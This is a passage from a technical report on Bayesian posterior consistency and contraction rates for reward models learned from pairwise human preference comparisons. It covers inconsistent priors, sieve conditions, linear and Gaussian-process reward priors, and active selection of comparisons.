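The other half of the prior is on rough densities. A rough density at level N splits the interval into 2N² equal pieces and equals 2 on half of them and 0 on the rest. The prior gives level N a weight proportional to 1/N² and makes all choices of pieces at that level equally likely. Every rough density is at Hellinger distance 0.77 from the uniform density, however fine the pieces are.

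The posterior divides its mass between the two halves of the prior in proportion to their evidence, which is the likelihood integrated over each half. The true density always has likelihood 1. A rough density has likelihood 2^n if it equals 2 at all n observations, and 0 otherwise. When the pieces are so small that no two observations share one, about 1 in 2^n rough densities equals 2 at every observation, so the average likelihood at that level is close to 1. Levels with N ≥ n have a combined weight of order 1/n, and Barron and colleagues show that the evidence for the rough half is at least about 0.04/n for large n.

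The likelihood of f_θ is exp(−nθ + √(2θ)S), where S is the sum of Φ⁻¹(x) over the observations. If S is zero or negative, the product of the likelihood and the prior density has an exponent of at most −(1/θ + nθ), which never exceeds −2√n. With 100 observations, the evidence for the smooth half is then below 10⁻⁸, while the evidence for the rough half is at least 0.0004.

Since S is negative infinitely often, Barron and colleagues conclude that the posterior mass of the rough half comes arbitrarily close to one infinitely often. The mass in fact converges to one, because a positive S adds only about n^(1/4) to the exponent, up to a very slowly growing factor, which cannot offset −2√n.

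Walker, Lijoi and Prunster (2005), in *Data tracking and the understanding of Bayesian consistency*, call the mechanism data tracking. The prior contains so many rough densities that, for any dataset, some of them happen to be high at every observation.

### A version for comparisons

The following adaptation to comparison data is an illustration constructed for this report. Suppose each prompt comes with one short and one long response, and g is the reward of the short one minus that of the long one. Because each prompt has only one pair, any function g is a possible reward difference. Prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, and Q draws their positions uniformly. Annotators are indifferent to length, so the true reward difference is g₀ = 0 and every choice probability is ½.

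The smooth half of the prior gives every short response the same bonus θ, again with a density proportional to exp(−1/θ) on (0, 1). The rough half draws the number of cells K with probability proportional to 1/K², divides the line into K equal cells, and sets g to +B or −B in each cell by a fair coin toss. With B = 2, each rough function predicts that 88% of annotators agree on every prompt, and its Hellinger distance from the truth is 0.43.

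In a cell with a single comparison, the two signs average out. Whichever response the annotator picks, the label has probability

$$\tfrac12\sigma(B) + \tfrac12\sigma(-B) = \tfrac12.$$

If all n comparisons fall in different cells, the average likelihood of the rough functions is therefore exactly 2^(−n), the same as the truth's. As in the birthday problem, avoiding shared cells typically requires K to be of order n². Partitions with at least n² cells have about 0.6/n² of the rough half's weight. After allowing for the half-and-half split and for partitions in which two comparisons share a cell, the evidence for the rough half is at least about 2^(−n) · 0.24/n².

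For the smooth half, suppose the labels split evenly. The likelihood of a bonus θ is 2^(−n)/cosh(θ/2)^n, or about 2^(−n)·exp(−nθ²/8). Including the prior density gives the exponent

$$-\frac{1}{\theta} - \frac{n\theta^2}{8},$$

which is largest at θ = (4/n)^(1/3), where it equals −0.945 n^(1/3).

With a million comparisons, this exponent is −94. The remaining factors in the integral lower the smooth half's log evidence, relative to 2^(−n), to about −99, and chance imbalance in the labels typically moves this by about 8 in either direction. The rough half's log evidence, on the same scale, is about −29. The posterior therefore favours the rough half by a factor of around e^70, even though every function in it is wrong on every prompt.

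This failure does not show up in small samples. With 100 comparisons, the logarithm is about −4 for the smooth half and typically about −8 for the rough half, so the smooth half has most of the posterior mass. The order reverses at some sample size in the thousands. An analyst who tested this prior on a few hundred simulated comparisons would probably conclude that it worked.

The failure also differs from that of the three-valued prior for the sky question, whose posterior became certain of a wrong value. Here, a new prompt almost always falls in a cell without labels, so the posterior gives g = 2 and g = −2 equal probability. The average prediction is 50%, which is correct, but the standard deviation of g stays at 2 however many labels arrive. An analyst would read this as strong preferences of unknown direction when there are no preferences.

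*Topics in Nonparametric Bayesian Statistics* (2026) argues that weak consistency, which the KL condition guarantees, is enough for most statistical and decision-related applications. This argument is fair if the analyst wants the average reward difference over a broad range of prompts, because the positive and negative cells cancel. It doesn't help an analyst who wants to know how uncertain the reward is on a particular prompt.

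### The condition that fails

Without the rough half, the posterior would contract at the rate ε_n = n^(−1/3). The smooth half puts prior mass of roughly e^(−1/ε) within ε of the truth, which satisfies the prior-mass condition at that rate, and it has very little entropy because it is a family with one parameter.

The sieve condition fails. There are 2^K sign patterns on K cells, so the entropy of the rough functions with at most K cells is about K log 2. A sieve with entropy cn can therefore include partitions with up to about cn/log 2 cells. The prior mass outside this sieve is of order 1/n, but the theorem of Barron and colleagues requires it to be exponentially small.

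For a Hellinger radius of 0.1, where c is 0.002, a million comparisons allow a sieve of up to about 2,900 cells. A sieve of that size leaves out roughly one ten-thousandth of the prior mass, which is far more than the mass close to the truth. A better sieve can't fix this, because the theorem would then prove that an inconsistent posterior is consistent.

Geometric weights repair the prior. If the probability of more than k cells is a^k for some a < 1, the prior mass outside the same sieve is at most

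$$a^{cn/\log 2} = \exp\Big(-\frac{c\,\log(1/a)}{\log 2}\,n\Big),$$

up to a constant factor. This is exponentially small for every c > 0, so the posterior is consistent. Castillo's version of the rate theorem, with its separate sequence for entropy, also gives contraction at n^(−1/3) for every a < 1. Barron and colleagues use geometric weights in a similar way for a prior on histograms, where the nth partition has about n/log n bins and weight proportional to a^n.

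The sieve condition is sufficient but not necessary. If θ has a uniform prior on (0, 1) instead of one that nearly vanishes at zero, the evidence for the smooth half, relative to 2^(−n), falls only like 1/√n, while that for the rough half still falls roughly like 1/n². The posterior is then consistent even with the original weights on K. The inconsistency therefore depends on both the rough half's excess mass on fine partitions and the smooth half's lack of mass near the truth.

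In a similar case, Choi and Ramamoorthi (2008), in *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions*, add a point mass at the truth to an inconsistent prior such as the 1999 one. Doob's theorem then guarantees consistency, because the truth has positive prior probability, but the posterior mass away from the truth does not vanish exponentially fast. They cite a theorem of Andrew Barron's that explains why. Under the KL condition, the posterior mass of a set vanishes exponentially fast if and only if suitable tests can distinguish the truth from all of the set except a part with exponentially small prior mass. A sieve proof therefore establishes exponential decay, which is more than consistency requires, so a prior can fail the proof's conditions and still be consistent.

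### A condition without a sieve

Walker (2004), in *New approaches to Bayesian consistency*, replaces the sieve with a condition on the whole prior. Divide the densities away from the truth into countably many sets A₁, A₂, …, each inside a small Hellinger ball that excludes the truth. If the KL condition holds and

$$\sum_j \sqrt{\Pi(A_j)} < \infty,$$

the posterior mass of these densities tends to zero with probability one.

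For each set A_j, the proof tracks the square root of the set's evidence divided by the likelihood of the truth. Averaging the densities in a small ball gives another density in the same ball, so the set's prediction for the next observation always stays some distance from the truth. Each observation therefore multiplies the expected square root by at most a fixed factor 1 − γ. The square root starts at √Π(A_j), so its expected total over all the sets after n observations is at most (1 − γ)^n times the sum above. If that sum is finite, the total is exponentially small, while the KL condition keeps the denominator of Bayes' rule from being exponentially small.

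Walker notes that the 1999 prior fails this test. Level N has mass of order 1/N², so the square roots are of order 1/N and their sum is infinite. In the comparison version with geometric weights, each of the 2^K sign patterns has mass proportional to (a/2)^K, so the square roots at level K sum to a multiple of (2a)^(K/2). The total over all levels is finite if a < ½. If a > ½ it is infinite, and it stays infinite when the patterns are grouped into small enough balls.

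The sieve argument works for every a < 1, so it covers more cases here. Choi and Ramamoorthi prove that if Walker's condition holds for balls of every size, then a suitable sieve with limited ordinary entropy exists. The converse is false, because geometric weights with a > ½ have such a sieve but don't satisfy Walker's condition.

Walker's condition can still be easier to verify. One of his examples is the Pólya tree, a prior that repeatedly halves an interval and divides the probability between the halves at random. The divisions must become more even at finer levels, and a precision parameter controls how quickly they do. Barron and colleagues prove consistency when this parameter is 8^k at level k, whereas Walker needs only k raised to a power slightly above 3.

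Analysts can also change the posterior instead of the prior. *Topics in Nonparametric Bayesian Statistics* reports a 2001 result of Walker and Hjort that suitably modified posteriors are strongly consistent under the KL condition alone. For example, in a fractional posterior that raises the likelihood to the power ½, the two signs in a cell no longer average to the truth, and each label multiplies the rough half's evidence by 0.91 relative to the truth. After 1,000 comparisons in separate cells, these factors multiply to e^(−97), while the main exponent for the smooth half gives about e^(−7.5).

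### How contrived the failure is

Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, argue that the 1999 example is not a practical concern. They describe it as the only known case in density estimation where the KL condition holds and Hellinger consistency fails, and they prove that its prior is inconsistent only when the truth is exactly uniform. They also show that, when likelihood ratios are suitably bounded, inconsistency requires the posterior to keep returning to densities whose likelihood exceeds the truth's by a factor of about e^(γn), for some γ > 0, and requires those densities to have prior mass of about e^(−γn). In their view, an analyst could match the prior to the truth this closely only by knowing the truth in advance.

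*A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (2026) disputes the belief that inconsistency arises only under contrived priors. But it recommends the KL condition as a safeguard, and the 1999 prior satisfies that condition and still fails.

The comparison version meets Bariletto and Walker's requirement without using the labels. Its posterior concentrates on rough functions whose signs agree with about 88% of the labels. These functions have a likelihood about e^(0.33n) times that of the truth, and their prior mass is about e^(−0.33n) because their signs are fair coin tosses. The prior does have to average to the truth, which here is indifference, but an analyst with no opinion about whether short or long responses are better would naturally choose such a prior.

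Research on binary labels supports this concern. Diaconis and Freedman first reported an inconsistency of this kind in *Nonparametric Binary Regression* (1993) and explained it in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*. In their model, each subject has an infinite sequence of binary features and gives a yes-or-no response. Under theory k, the probability of "yes" depends only on the first k features, and the probabilities for the 2^k patterns of those features have independent uniform priors. Theory k has prior weight w_k. The data contain 2^n subjects, one for each pattern of the first n features.

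The posterior is consistent at every truth except possibly a constant probability of ½, where consistency depends on the weights. It is consistent there if w_k is proportional to 2^(−k), but inconsistent if w_k is proportional to 1/(k+1)². The reason is the same as for single-comparison cells. Theory n gives each subject a separate coin with an unknown bias, and one toss of such a coin is indistinguishable from a fair toss. Theory 0 is correct but has to estimate one shared bias, which lowers its evidence by a factor of about 2^(n/2), the square root of the number of subjects. This prior has no component that nearly vanishes at the truth, and hierarchical priors of this sort are common.

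Coram and Lalley (2006), in *Consistency of Bayes Estimators of a Binary Regression Function*, study step functions whose jumps can occur anywhere on an interval. They prove that the posterior is consistent whenever the true function is not the constant ½, for any prior that sets no upper limit on the number of jumps. The 1999 sieve condition would require the prior probability of m or more jumps to fall at least as fast as m^(−Cm) for some C > 0. They consider this far too strict and warn that a prior which falls this fast may make the posterior favour functions that are too simple.

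The comparison version behaves the same way. Suppose 73% of annotators preferred the short response on every prompt. On partitions with one comparison per cell, the rough functions would still predict an even split on average, and their evidence would shrink relative to the truth by a factor of e^(−0.111n). A single cell with g = 2 would fit better, but it overstates the preference, so its likelihood would still shrink by a factor of about e^(−0.083n). The smooth half contains bonuses arbitrarily close to the true difference of 1, so it would take almost all the posterior mass. Since annotators in real data have clear preferences on many prompts, a prior with a single K for all prompts is unlikely to fail like this. But a prior that draws K and θ separately for each topic can fail on the topics where annotators are indifferent while the posterior converges correctly on the others.

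## A linear reward on fixed features

A linear reward rules out the rough functions that caused the failure above, because it has only finitely many unknown numbers. Let φ(x, y) be a frozen embedding, a list of d numbers that a pretrained language model computes for a prompt and response and that stays fixed while the analyst learns from comparisons. The reward function is

$$r(x,y) = \theta \cdot \phi(x,y),$$

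and the only unknown is the weight vector θ. Write Δ(z) = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y') for the feature difference of a comparison, so that g(z) = θ·Δ(z). Scale the features to have norm at most 1, and give each weight an independent standard normal prior. Every reward then has a prior variance of at most 1.

### Checking the three conditions

A feature difference has norm at most 2, so two weight vectors at distance t give reward differences within 2t of each other on every comparison. The distance between two weight vectors therefore bounds the distance between their reward differences for any Q.

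For the sieve, take all weight vectors of norm at most B. Reward differences that are 4ε apart in L2(Q) come from weights at least 2ε apart, and the ball of radius B holds at most (3B/ε)^d such weights. The entropy condition therefore holds if

$$d \log\frac{3B}{\epsilon_n} \le n\epsilon_n^2.$$

The Gaussian tails determine B. The norm of a standard normal vector exceeds √d + t with probability at most e^(−t²/2), so the sieve condition holds with

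$$B = \sqrt{d} + \sqrt{2(C+4)\,n\epsilon_n^2}.$$

B grows slowly enough that it adds little to the entropy. Under a prior with heavier tails, such as a multivariate Student t with ν degrees of freedom, the mass outside the ball falls only like B^(−ν), so B would have to grow exponentially in nε_n². The entropy condition would then fail unless ν were at least (C+4)d. This limitation comes from using balls as the sieve, and such a prior can still give a consistent posterior.

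The prior-mass condition needs enough probability within ε_n/2 of the true weights θ₀. A continuous positive density gives a small ball a mass roughly equal to the density times the volume, which is a constant times ε_n^d. For the standard normal prior, an explicit lower bound is

$$\Pi\big(\|\theta-\theta_0\| \le \delta\big) \ge e^{-\|\theta_0\|^2/2}\;\Pi\big(\|\theta\| \le \delta\big).$$

The negative logarithm of this mass grows like d log(1/ε_n), as does the entropy, so all three conditions hold with ε_n of order √(d log n / n).

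### 512 features and 100,000 comparisons

Take d = 512, n = 100,000 and C = 1, and suppose θ₀ has norm √512, or about 22.6, which is typical of a draw from the prior. Solving the entropy condition together with the formula for B gives

$$\epsilon_n \approx 0.204, \qquad n\epsilon_n^2 \approx 4{,}150, \qquad B \approx 226.$$

The prior mass near θ₀ is at least e^(−2770), which exceeds the required e^(−4150). The conditions therefore hold, and the rate at this sample size is 0.204.

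However, the resulting guarantee rules out nothing. The proof requires M to be about 6.3, which makes the radius 1.29, but no choice probability is more than 0.77 from an even split in Hellinger distance. By the same calculation, it would take about 22 million comparisons to reduce the radius to 0.1.

### The surplus logarithm

With 512 unknown weights, we would expect an error of order √(d/n), which is 0.072 here. The rate of 0.204 is larger by a factor of √8.1, where 8.1 is log(3B/ε_n). The logarithm appears because the entropy condition counts the ε_n-balls needed to cover the whole sieve, even though most of them are far from the truth and easy to rule out with the data.

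Theorem 2.4 of the 2000 paper counts only the alternatives at a comparable distance from the truth. Ghosal and van der Vaart (2007), in *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions for Noniid Observations*, generalise it. For independent observations, their version replaces the entropy condition with

$$\sup_{\epsilon > \epsilon_n} \log N\big(\epsilon/36,\ \{\theta \in \Theta_n : h(\theta,\theta_0) < \epsilon\},\ h\big) \le n\epsilon_n^2,$$

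where Θ_n is the sieve and h(θ, θ₀) is the Hellinger distance between the two choice models. This count depends on d but not on ε, so the logarithm of 1/ε disappears.

The prior-mass condition contains a logarithm of its own, since the mass ε_n^d is smaller than e^(−Cnε_n²) when nε_n² is only a multiple of d. The refined theorem therefore compares the prior mass of a shell around the truth with the mass of the KL-type ball B_n at the centre:

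$$\frac{\Pi\big(j\epsilon_n < h(\theta,\theta_0) \le 2j\epsilon_n\big)}{\Pi(B_n)} \le e^{n\epsilon_n^2 j^2/4} \quad \text{for all large } j.$$

Both masses are proportional to ε_n^d, so this factor cancels in their ratio, which is at most (cj)^d for some constant c. The right side exceeds this bound for large j once nε_n² is a fixed multiple of d, so the rate is √(d/n).

These calculations treat Hellinger distance as proportional, up to constants, to the distance between weights, which is true only near θ₀. To handle this, we can apply the theorem twice. If the comparisons identify θ, the first application, with the logarithm, shows that the posterior concentrates on a small ball around θ₀, and the second is carried out inside that ball.

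The improvement is asymptotic, and the refined count has its own constants. At 100,000 comparisons, it lowers the 8.1 to about 5.2 if reward differences stay between −2 and 2, but still gives 8.1 if they range from −8 to 8.

### From choice probabilities to weights

So far the conclusion concerns choice probabilities on comparisons from Q. To say anything about θ, the analyst needs the feature differences to span the whole d-dimensional space under Q. Equivalently, the matrix

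$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\Delta(z)\Delta(z)^\top\big]$$

must have a smallest eigenvalue λ above zero. Since ‖g − g₀‖² = (θ − θ₀)ᵀΣ(θ − θ₀), it follows that

$$\|\theta-\theta_0\| \le \frac{\|g-g_0\|}{\sqrt{\lambda}}.$$

The spanning condition also prevents θ from diverging while the choice probabilities converge, because very large weights would predict near-unanimous labels on some share of the comparisons.

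The condition fails if one feature describes only the prompt, or if length is a feature and Q always pairs responses of equal length. In the second case, the posterior gives no information about how annotators would compare a long response with a short one.

Even when the condition holds, λ may be small. The eigenvalues of Σ add up to the average squared norm of Δ, which is at most 4, so with 512 features λ is at most 0.0078. With an error of 0.1 in reward differences, the weights can then be off by 1.1 or more along the least-tested direction.

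This argument assumes, but does not prove, that the true reward is linear in these features. Suppose the features measure politeness and length separately, but annotators value politeness only in short responses. Then no θ reproduces that preference, so the prior gives zero probability to small KL neighbourhoods of the truth, as the three-valued prior did when the true difference was 2. The posterior can still concentrate tightly on a wrong linear model. A richer embedding makes linearity more plausible but increases d, and the number of comparisons needed for a given error grows at least in proportion to d.

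### Comparisons chosen in light of earlier answers

The theorem also assumes independent comparisons. Annotation is expensive, so developers may prefer to choose each pair after seeing the previous labels, which makes the observations dependent. The formula for the posterior stays the same, because the selection rule uses past data but not the unknown θ, and its probabilities cancel just as Q did. But the proof has to change, because it used independence both to control the likelihood ratio near the truth and to construct the tests.

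Ghosal and van der Vaart state their general theorem for the joint distribution of the whole dataset. It applies wherever tests can separate the truth from small balls of alternatives with exponentially small error probabilities, provided the entropy and prior-mass conditions also hold. They then work out particular cases, including independent observations with different distributions, where the distance is the square root of the average squared Hellinger distance over the observations. This case suits a list of comparisons fixed in advance, and the guarantee then applies to the comparisons on the list rather than to a distribution Q.

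Another of their theorems covers stationary Markov chains whose dependence fades quickly enough. It could apply to an annotator whose answer depends partly on the previous one. Active selection fits neither case, since the next pair can depend on the entire history. The general theorem could still cover it, but someone would have to construct the tests.

The October 2026 consistency theorem of Jayasinghe and colleagues directly covers active selection for a fixed list of items. The reward for such a list is linear, with a separate feature for each item that equals 1 for that item and 0 for the others, so the weights are the items' scores. The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry labels and a Gaussian prior, and it requires every pair to keep a positive share of the comparisons.

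The proof uses a martingale argument instead of assuming independence. Given the history, the expected log-likelihood ratio of a candidate θ to the truth on the next label is minus the KL divergence for the chosen pair. Deviations from this expectation average to zero, even though earlier labels influenced the choice of pair. Since every pair keeps appearing, KL divergence accumulates at a steady rate for any θ at a fixed distance from the truth, and the likelihood of θ relative to the truth falls exponentially.

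For very large scores, the paper cites a standard sieve argument without giving details. No sieve is needed, because the log-likelihood is concave. Let K be the number of comparisons. If the log-likelihood is at least cK below its value at the truth everywhere on a sphere centered at the truth, it is also at least cK below that value everywhere outside the sphere. The same steps work for bounded features if the smallest eigenvalue of the average of ΔΔᵀ over the chosen comparisons stays above a positive constant. Jayasinghe and colleagues don't treat that case, but it is the one that matters for language models, because their response pairs rarely repeat.

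Not every pair has to keep appearing. If an analyst alternates between comparing A with B and B with C, the pair A and C never appears. But the difference between their scores is the sum of the differences for the other two pairs, which can be estimated from the data.

This probably explains the simulation results in the same paper. With 15 items and 450 comparisons, a rule that always picks the pair with the most uncertain outcome used only 49% of the possible pairs, and a rule designed to separate the items' scores used 66%. Both still converged towards the correct ranking. Choosing a random pair 20% of the time raised these figures to 72% and 81%, but the final ranking was about as accurate or slightly less accurate.

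Random exploration of this kind satisfies the theorem's condition, because each of the 105 pairs has a long-run share of at least 0.2/105, or 0.19%. The paper also counts two other rules as satisfying the condition because they used 99% of the pairs. This doesn't show that they do, since a pair that appears once in 450 comparisons may never appear again.

### The normal limit

Under a further assumption, Jayasinghe and colleagues show that the posterior approaches a normal distribution. A result of this kind is called a Bernstein-von Mises theorem. It uses the Fisher information, which measures how much the labels reveal about θ. One comparison contributes

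$$\sigma(g_0)\,\big(1-\sigma(g_0)\big)\,\Delta\Delta^\top,$$

which is largest when annotators are evenly split. The assumption is that the average contribution per comparison converges to a limit Ī that is positive definite on scores summing to zero. Then, in total variation distance,

$$\sqrt{K}\,(\theta - \hat\theta_K) \mid \text{data} \;\approx\; N\big(0,\ \bar{I}^{-1}\big),$$

where θ̂_K is the maximum likelihood estimate after K comparisons, and the approximation error tends to zero in probability.

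The requirement that the average information converge is separate from the requirement on pair frequencies. A schedule might favour one pair for ten comparisons, another for the next hundred, the first again for the next thousand, and so on. Every pair's share of the comparisons can then stay positive without converging, in which case the consistency theorem applies but the normal limit result does not.

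In the sky example, with a true difference of 1, each label contributes information of 0.197. After 400 labels, the posterior standard deviation of g is about 1/√(400 × 0.197), or 0.11. The maximum likelihood estimate also has a standard deviation of about 0.11 across samples of 400 labels. Because the two match, a 95% posterior interval has about 95% coverage for large samples. A contraction rate alone does not guarantee this match. The normal limit also motivates the Laplace approximations that practitioners use for linear reward heads.

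It follows that if no two true scores are equal, the posterior probability of the correct ranking tends to one. If two are equal, neither order is correct, and the posterior need not settle on either.

The normal limit also gives a more realistic estimate of the error in the 512-feature example. If the normal approximation is accurate at n = 100,000, a typical posterior draw lies at a Hellinger distance of about √(d/2n), or 0.05, from the truth. For an evenly split comparison, that is the difference between 50% and 55%. The proof of the contraction theorem gave a radius of 1.29. A typical distance of 0.1 takes about 26,000 comparisons by the normal approximation, whereas the proof requires 22 million. But the approximation is a limit for a fixed number of weights, and the theorem behind it gives no number of comparisons at which it becomes accurate.

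### Assumed consistency and computable bounds

Some analyses of reward learning take consistency as a premise. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, study an algorithm that chooses policies by adding their expected reward to the information that their outcomes should provide. They measure its Bayesian regret, which is the total reward lost relative to the best policy, averaged over environments drawn from the prior. For linear rewards and one-step tasks, they bound the regret over T rounds by

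$$2\sqrt{d\,T \log K_{\mathcal F}(\epsilon)} + T\epsilon + T_0,$$

where K_𝓕(ε) is a covering number for the functions that describe the environment.

The bound explicitly assumes that the posterior over environments is strongly consistent, and a supporting lemma assumes that a strongly consistent estimator exists. The bound also depends on T₀, a number of rounds after which the posterior is close enough to its limit. T₀ doesn't depend on T, but it can't be calculated from consistency without a rate, so the bound could be useless for any practical number of rounds.

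The assumption is also too strong as stated. Qi and colleagues learn rewards only from preferences between trajectories of equal length, so adding 0.1 to the reward of every step does not change any label. If the prior allows both reward functions, no estimator can tell them apart. Regret depends only on differences in reward, so consistency for those differences might be enough. Doob's theorem would be a natural way to prove this, since an exceptional set of prior probability zero does not affect an average over the prior. The true reward differences would still have to be identifiable from the comparisons the algorithm selects.

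Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead derive a finite-sample error bound in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their non-Bayesian analysis concerns the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ and assumes independent comparisons, bounded parameters and a true reward within the model. It also needs α, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of ΔΔᵀ over the dataset, to be positive; if α is zero, the bound is uninformative. This is the spanning condition for the observed sample, and the analyst can check it.

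They give one bound in terms of the true parameters and another in terms of the fitted ones, because for nonlinear rewards the matrix depends on the parameters and only the fitted ones are known. For a linear reward the matrix is the same in both cases, so both bounds are computable. The first becomes

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big((\hat\theta-\theta_0)\cdot\Delta(z_i)\big)^2\Big)^{1/2} \le \frac{1}{\zeta}\sqrt{\frac{d + 2\sqrt{d\log(2/\delta)} + 2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

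with probability at least 1 − δ, where ζ is the smallest value of σ(g)(1 − σ(g)) that the model allows.

With 512 features, 100,000 comparisons, δ = 0.05 and reward differences between −2 and 2, ζ is 0.105 and the bound is 0.74. The bound based on fitted parameters is at least 69 in the same setting, which is uninformative because two reward differences in this range are at most 4 apart. The first bound is therefore the better choice for a linear reward. It is still loose, since the normal limit suggests an error of roughly 0.14 to 0.22, but it doesn't depend on unknown constants or an unspecified sample size.

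The eigenvalue α can also guide data collection. In a simulated robot task with an 84-parameter reward model, Chen and colleagues trained on 100 preferences and then collected 50 more trajectories. The model's accuracy rose from 73% to 77% when they chose these trajectories at random, and to 96% when they chose them to increase the smallest eigenvalue. This is a single small experiment with a known reward function, but it suggests that how well the comparisons span the feature space can matter more than how many there are.

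## A Gaussian process prior over rewards

A linear reward cannot represent a preference for politeness only in short responses unless the analyst supplies a feature for it. A Gaussian process prior removes this restriction by treating the whole reward function as unknown. Under this prior, the reward is a random function whose values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. Its mean is usually zero, and a kernel k(u, u') gives the covariance between its values at u and u'.

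Let u be the embedding of a prompt and response, with d coordinates, and write the reward as r(u). A popular kernel is the squared exponential,

$$k(u,u') = \exp\Big(-\frac{\|u-u'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\Big),$$

where the length scale ℓ sets how far apart two responses must be before their rewards become nearly independent. The linear reward with standard normal weights is also a Gaussian process, with kernel u·u'.

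Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, trace the use of these priors for preferences to a 2005 paper by Chu and Ghahramani. They explain that a Gaussian process on r makes the reward difference g(u, v) = r(u) − r(v) a Gaussian process too, with kernel

$$k_g\big((u,v),(u',v')\big) = k(u,u') + k(v,v') - k(u,v') - k(v,u').$$

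Learning from comparisons then becomes binary classification with g as the unknown function. With the squared exponential kernel, if two responses are a quarter of a length scale apart, their reward difference has a prior standard deviation of 0.25, so the choice probability is likely between 38% and 62%. For distant responses, the standard deviation is 1.41 and the likely range is 6% to 94%.

Every draw of g satisfies g(u, v) = −g(v, u) and g(u, w) = g(u, v) + g(v, w), so preferences cannot form a cycle. An ordinary classifier that takes both items as input has to learn this from data. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated a person choosing between combinations of room temperature and humidity. After 130 comparisons, the model with the difference kernel predicted 95% of new choices, against 86% for a standard Gaussian process classifier and 85% for a small neural network. The simulated person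 had a utility function, which favours the model that assumes one.

Exact computation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of comparisons, and the posterior has no closed form when the labels are binary, so practitioners approximate it. The theorems below concern the exact posterior.

### Ghosal and Roy's theorem

Ghosal and Roy (2006), in *Posterior Consistency of Gaussian Process Prior for Nonparametric Binary Regression*, prove consistency for a model very close to this one. Each observation has a covariate u in d dimensions and a yes-or-no label, with

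$$P(\text{yes} \mid u) = p(u) = H(\eta(u)).$$

Here H is a known increasing curve such as the logistic function, and η has a Gaussian process prior with kernel k₀(λu, λu')/τ. A larger λ makes η vary faster, a larger τ makes it smaller, and both have priors of their own. The theorem has four assumptions:

- **Bounded covariates.** All values of u lie in a bounded region.
- **A smooth kernel.** k₀ has continuous partial derivatives up to order 2m + 2 for some whole number m, and the prior on λ covers all positive values. The prior mean must satisfy the same condition as the true function below.
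- **A reachable truth.** Finite sums of the form Σ aᵢk₀(λu, λtᵢ), with any λ, any weights aᵢ and any points tᵢ, come arbitrarily close to the true function η₀ in supremum norm.
- **A growth condition.** Choose λ_n and τ_n so that λ > λ_n and τ < τ_n each have prior probability e^(−cn) for some c > 0. Then for any positive b₁ and b₂, however large b₁ or small b₂, there must be such sequences and a sequence M_n with

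$$M_n^2\,\tau_n\,\lambda_n^{-2m} \ge b_1 n \qquad \text{and} \qquad M_n^{d/m} \le b_2 n.$$

(The paper prints λ_n^(−2) in the first inequality, but its proof needs λ_n^(−2m).)

The sieve consists of all functions η for which η and its partial derivatives up to order m stay below M_n in absolute value. The first inequality keeps the prior mass outside the sieve small, and the second limits the sieve's entropy.

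**Prior mass outside the sieve.** The derivatives of a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel are also Gaussian processes. Over a bounded region, the largest value of such a process has tails almost as thin as a normal variable's. The probability that a derivative exceeds M_n somewhere in the region is therefore at most about exp(−aM_n²/s²), where s² is the derivative's largest variance and a is a constant. The variance of an mth derivative is proportional to λ^(2m)/τ, which is at most a multiple of λ_n^(2m)/τ_n except for values of λ and τ with exponentially small prior probability. The first inequality then makes aM_n²/s² at least a multiple of n.

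**Entropy of the sieve.** Cut the region into small cubes and approximate η on each cube by a polynomial. With mth derivatives below M_n, cubes of side about (ε/M_n)^(1/m) give an error of order ε, and it takes about (M_n/ε)^(d/m) of them to fill the region. The entropy in supremum norm is of the same order,

$$\log N(\epsilon, \Theta_n, \|\cdot\|_\infty) \le K\,(M_n/\epsilon)^{d/m},$$

where Θ_n is the sieve and K is a constant. By the second inequality, this is at most Kb₂ε^(−d/m)n. Since b₂ can be as small as the proof requires, the entropy is below any chosen multiple of n.

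Ghosal and Roy write the process as an infinite sum of fixed functions with independent normal coefficients. The first N terms have positive probability of being close to the corresponding terms of the true function, because a normal vector can fall near any point. When N is large, the remaining terms are uniformly small with probability close to one. The two parts are independent, so the whole sum has positive probability of being within ε of the true function, for any ε > 0. The prior therefore satisfies Schwartz's KL condition.

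The general theorem of Ghosal, Ghosh and Ramamoorthi from 1999, which needs no brackets, then yields

$$\Pi\Big(p : \int |p(u)-p_0(u)|\,dQ(u) > \epsilon \;\Big|\; \text{data}\Big) \to 0 \quad \text{in probability},$$

for every ε > 0, where Q is the distribution of the covariates. A second version covers covariates fixed in advance and averages the error over the list of design points. To test a candidate p, it looks only at points where p exceeds the true probability by more than ε, or only at points where it falls short by that much, and checks whether the labels there deviate in the same direction.

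### How restrictive the growth condition is

Even with the most favourable priors on λ and τ, the two inequalities can both hold only if m > d/2, so the kernel needs at least d + 3 derivatives. The squared exponential kernel has infinitely many and meets this requirement in any dimension. The Matérn kernel with smoothness 5/2, another common choice, has four continuous derivatives and meets it only for d = 1.

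The priors on λ and τ also matter. Ghosal and Roy warn that a gamma prior on τ, the conjugate choice, puts too much probability near zero. The resulting prior on functions has heavy tails, which caused the same difficulty for the Student t prior on linear weights. For a prior on λ with tails of the form e^(−bL^s), they find that s must exceed the dimension d. An exponential prior has s = 1, so it fails this condition even in one dimension. These conditions come from the sieve proof, and priors that violate them may still give consistent posteriors.

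### Replacing single responses with comparisons

The theorem as stated doesn't apply to the reward difference g(u, v) if we treat (u, v) as one covariate with 2d coordinates. Ghosal and Roy assume a nonsingular kernel, but the kernel of g is singular because g(u, u) is always zero and g(v, u) is determined by g(u, v). Doubling the dimension would also double the smoothness requirement, from m > d/2 to m > d.

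Placing the sieve on r removes both problems. The process r has an ordinary kernel in d dimensions, so the bound on the prior mass outside the sieve is unchanged. The entropy bound changes only by a constant factor under the earlier conversion from r to g, and the same conversion gives the KL condition for g₀ from prior mass near a true reward function r₀. The 1999 theorem then gives consistency for the choice probabilities σ(g(z)), averaged over the comparison distribution Q.

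Ghosal and Roy do not state this version, but each step follows from their lemmas and the earlier inequalities for comparison data. The assumption about the truth is slightly weaker, because it has to hold for only one of the equivalent reward functions that produce g₀.

### The concentration function

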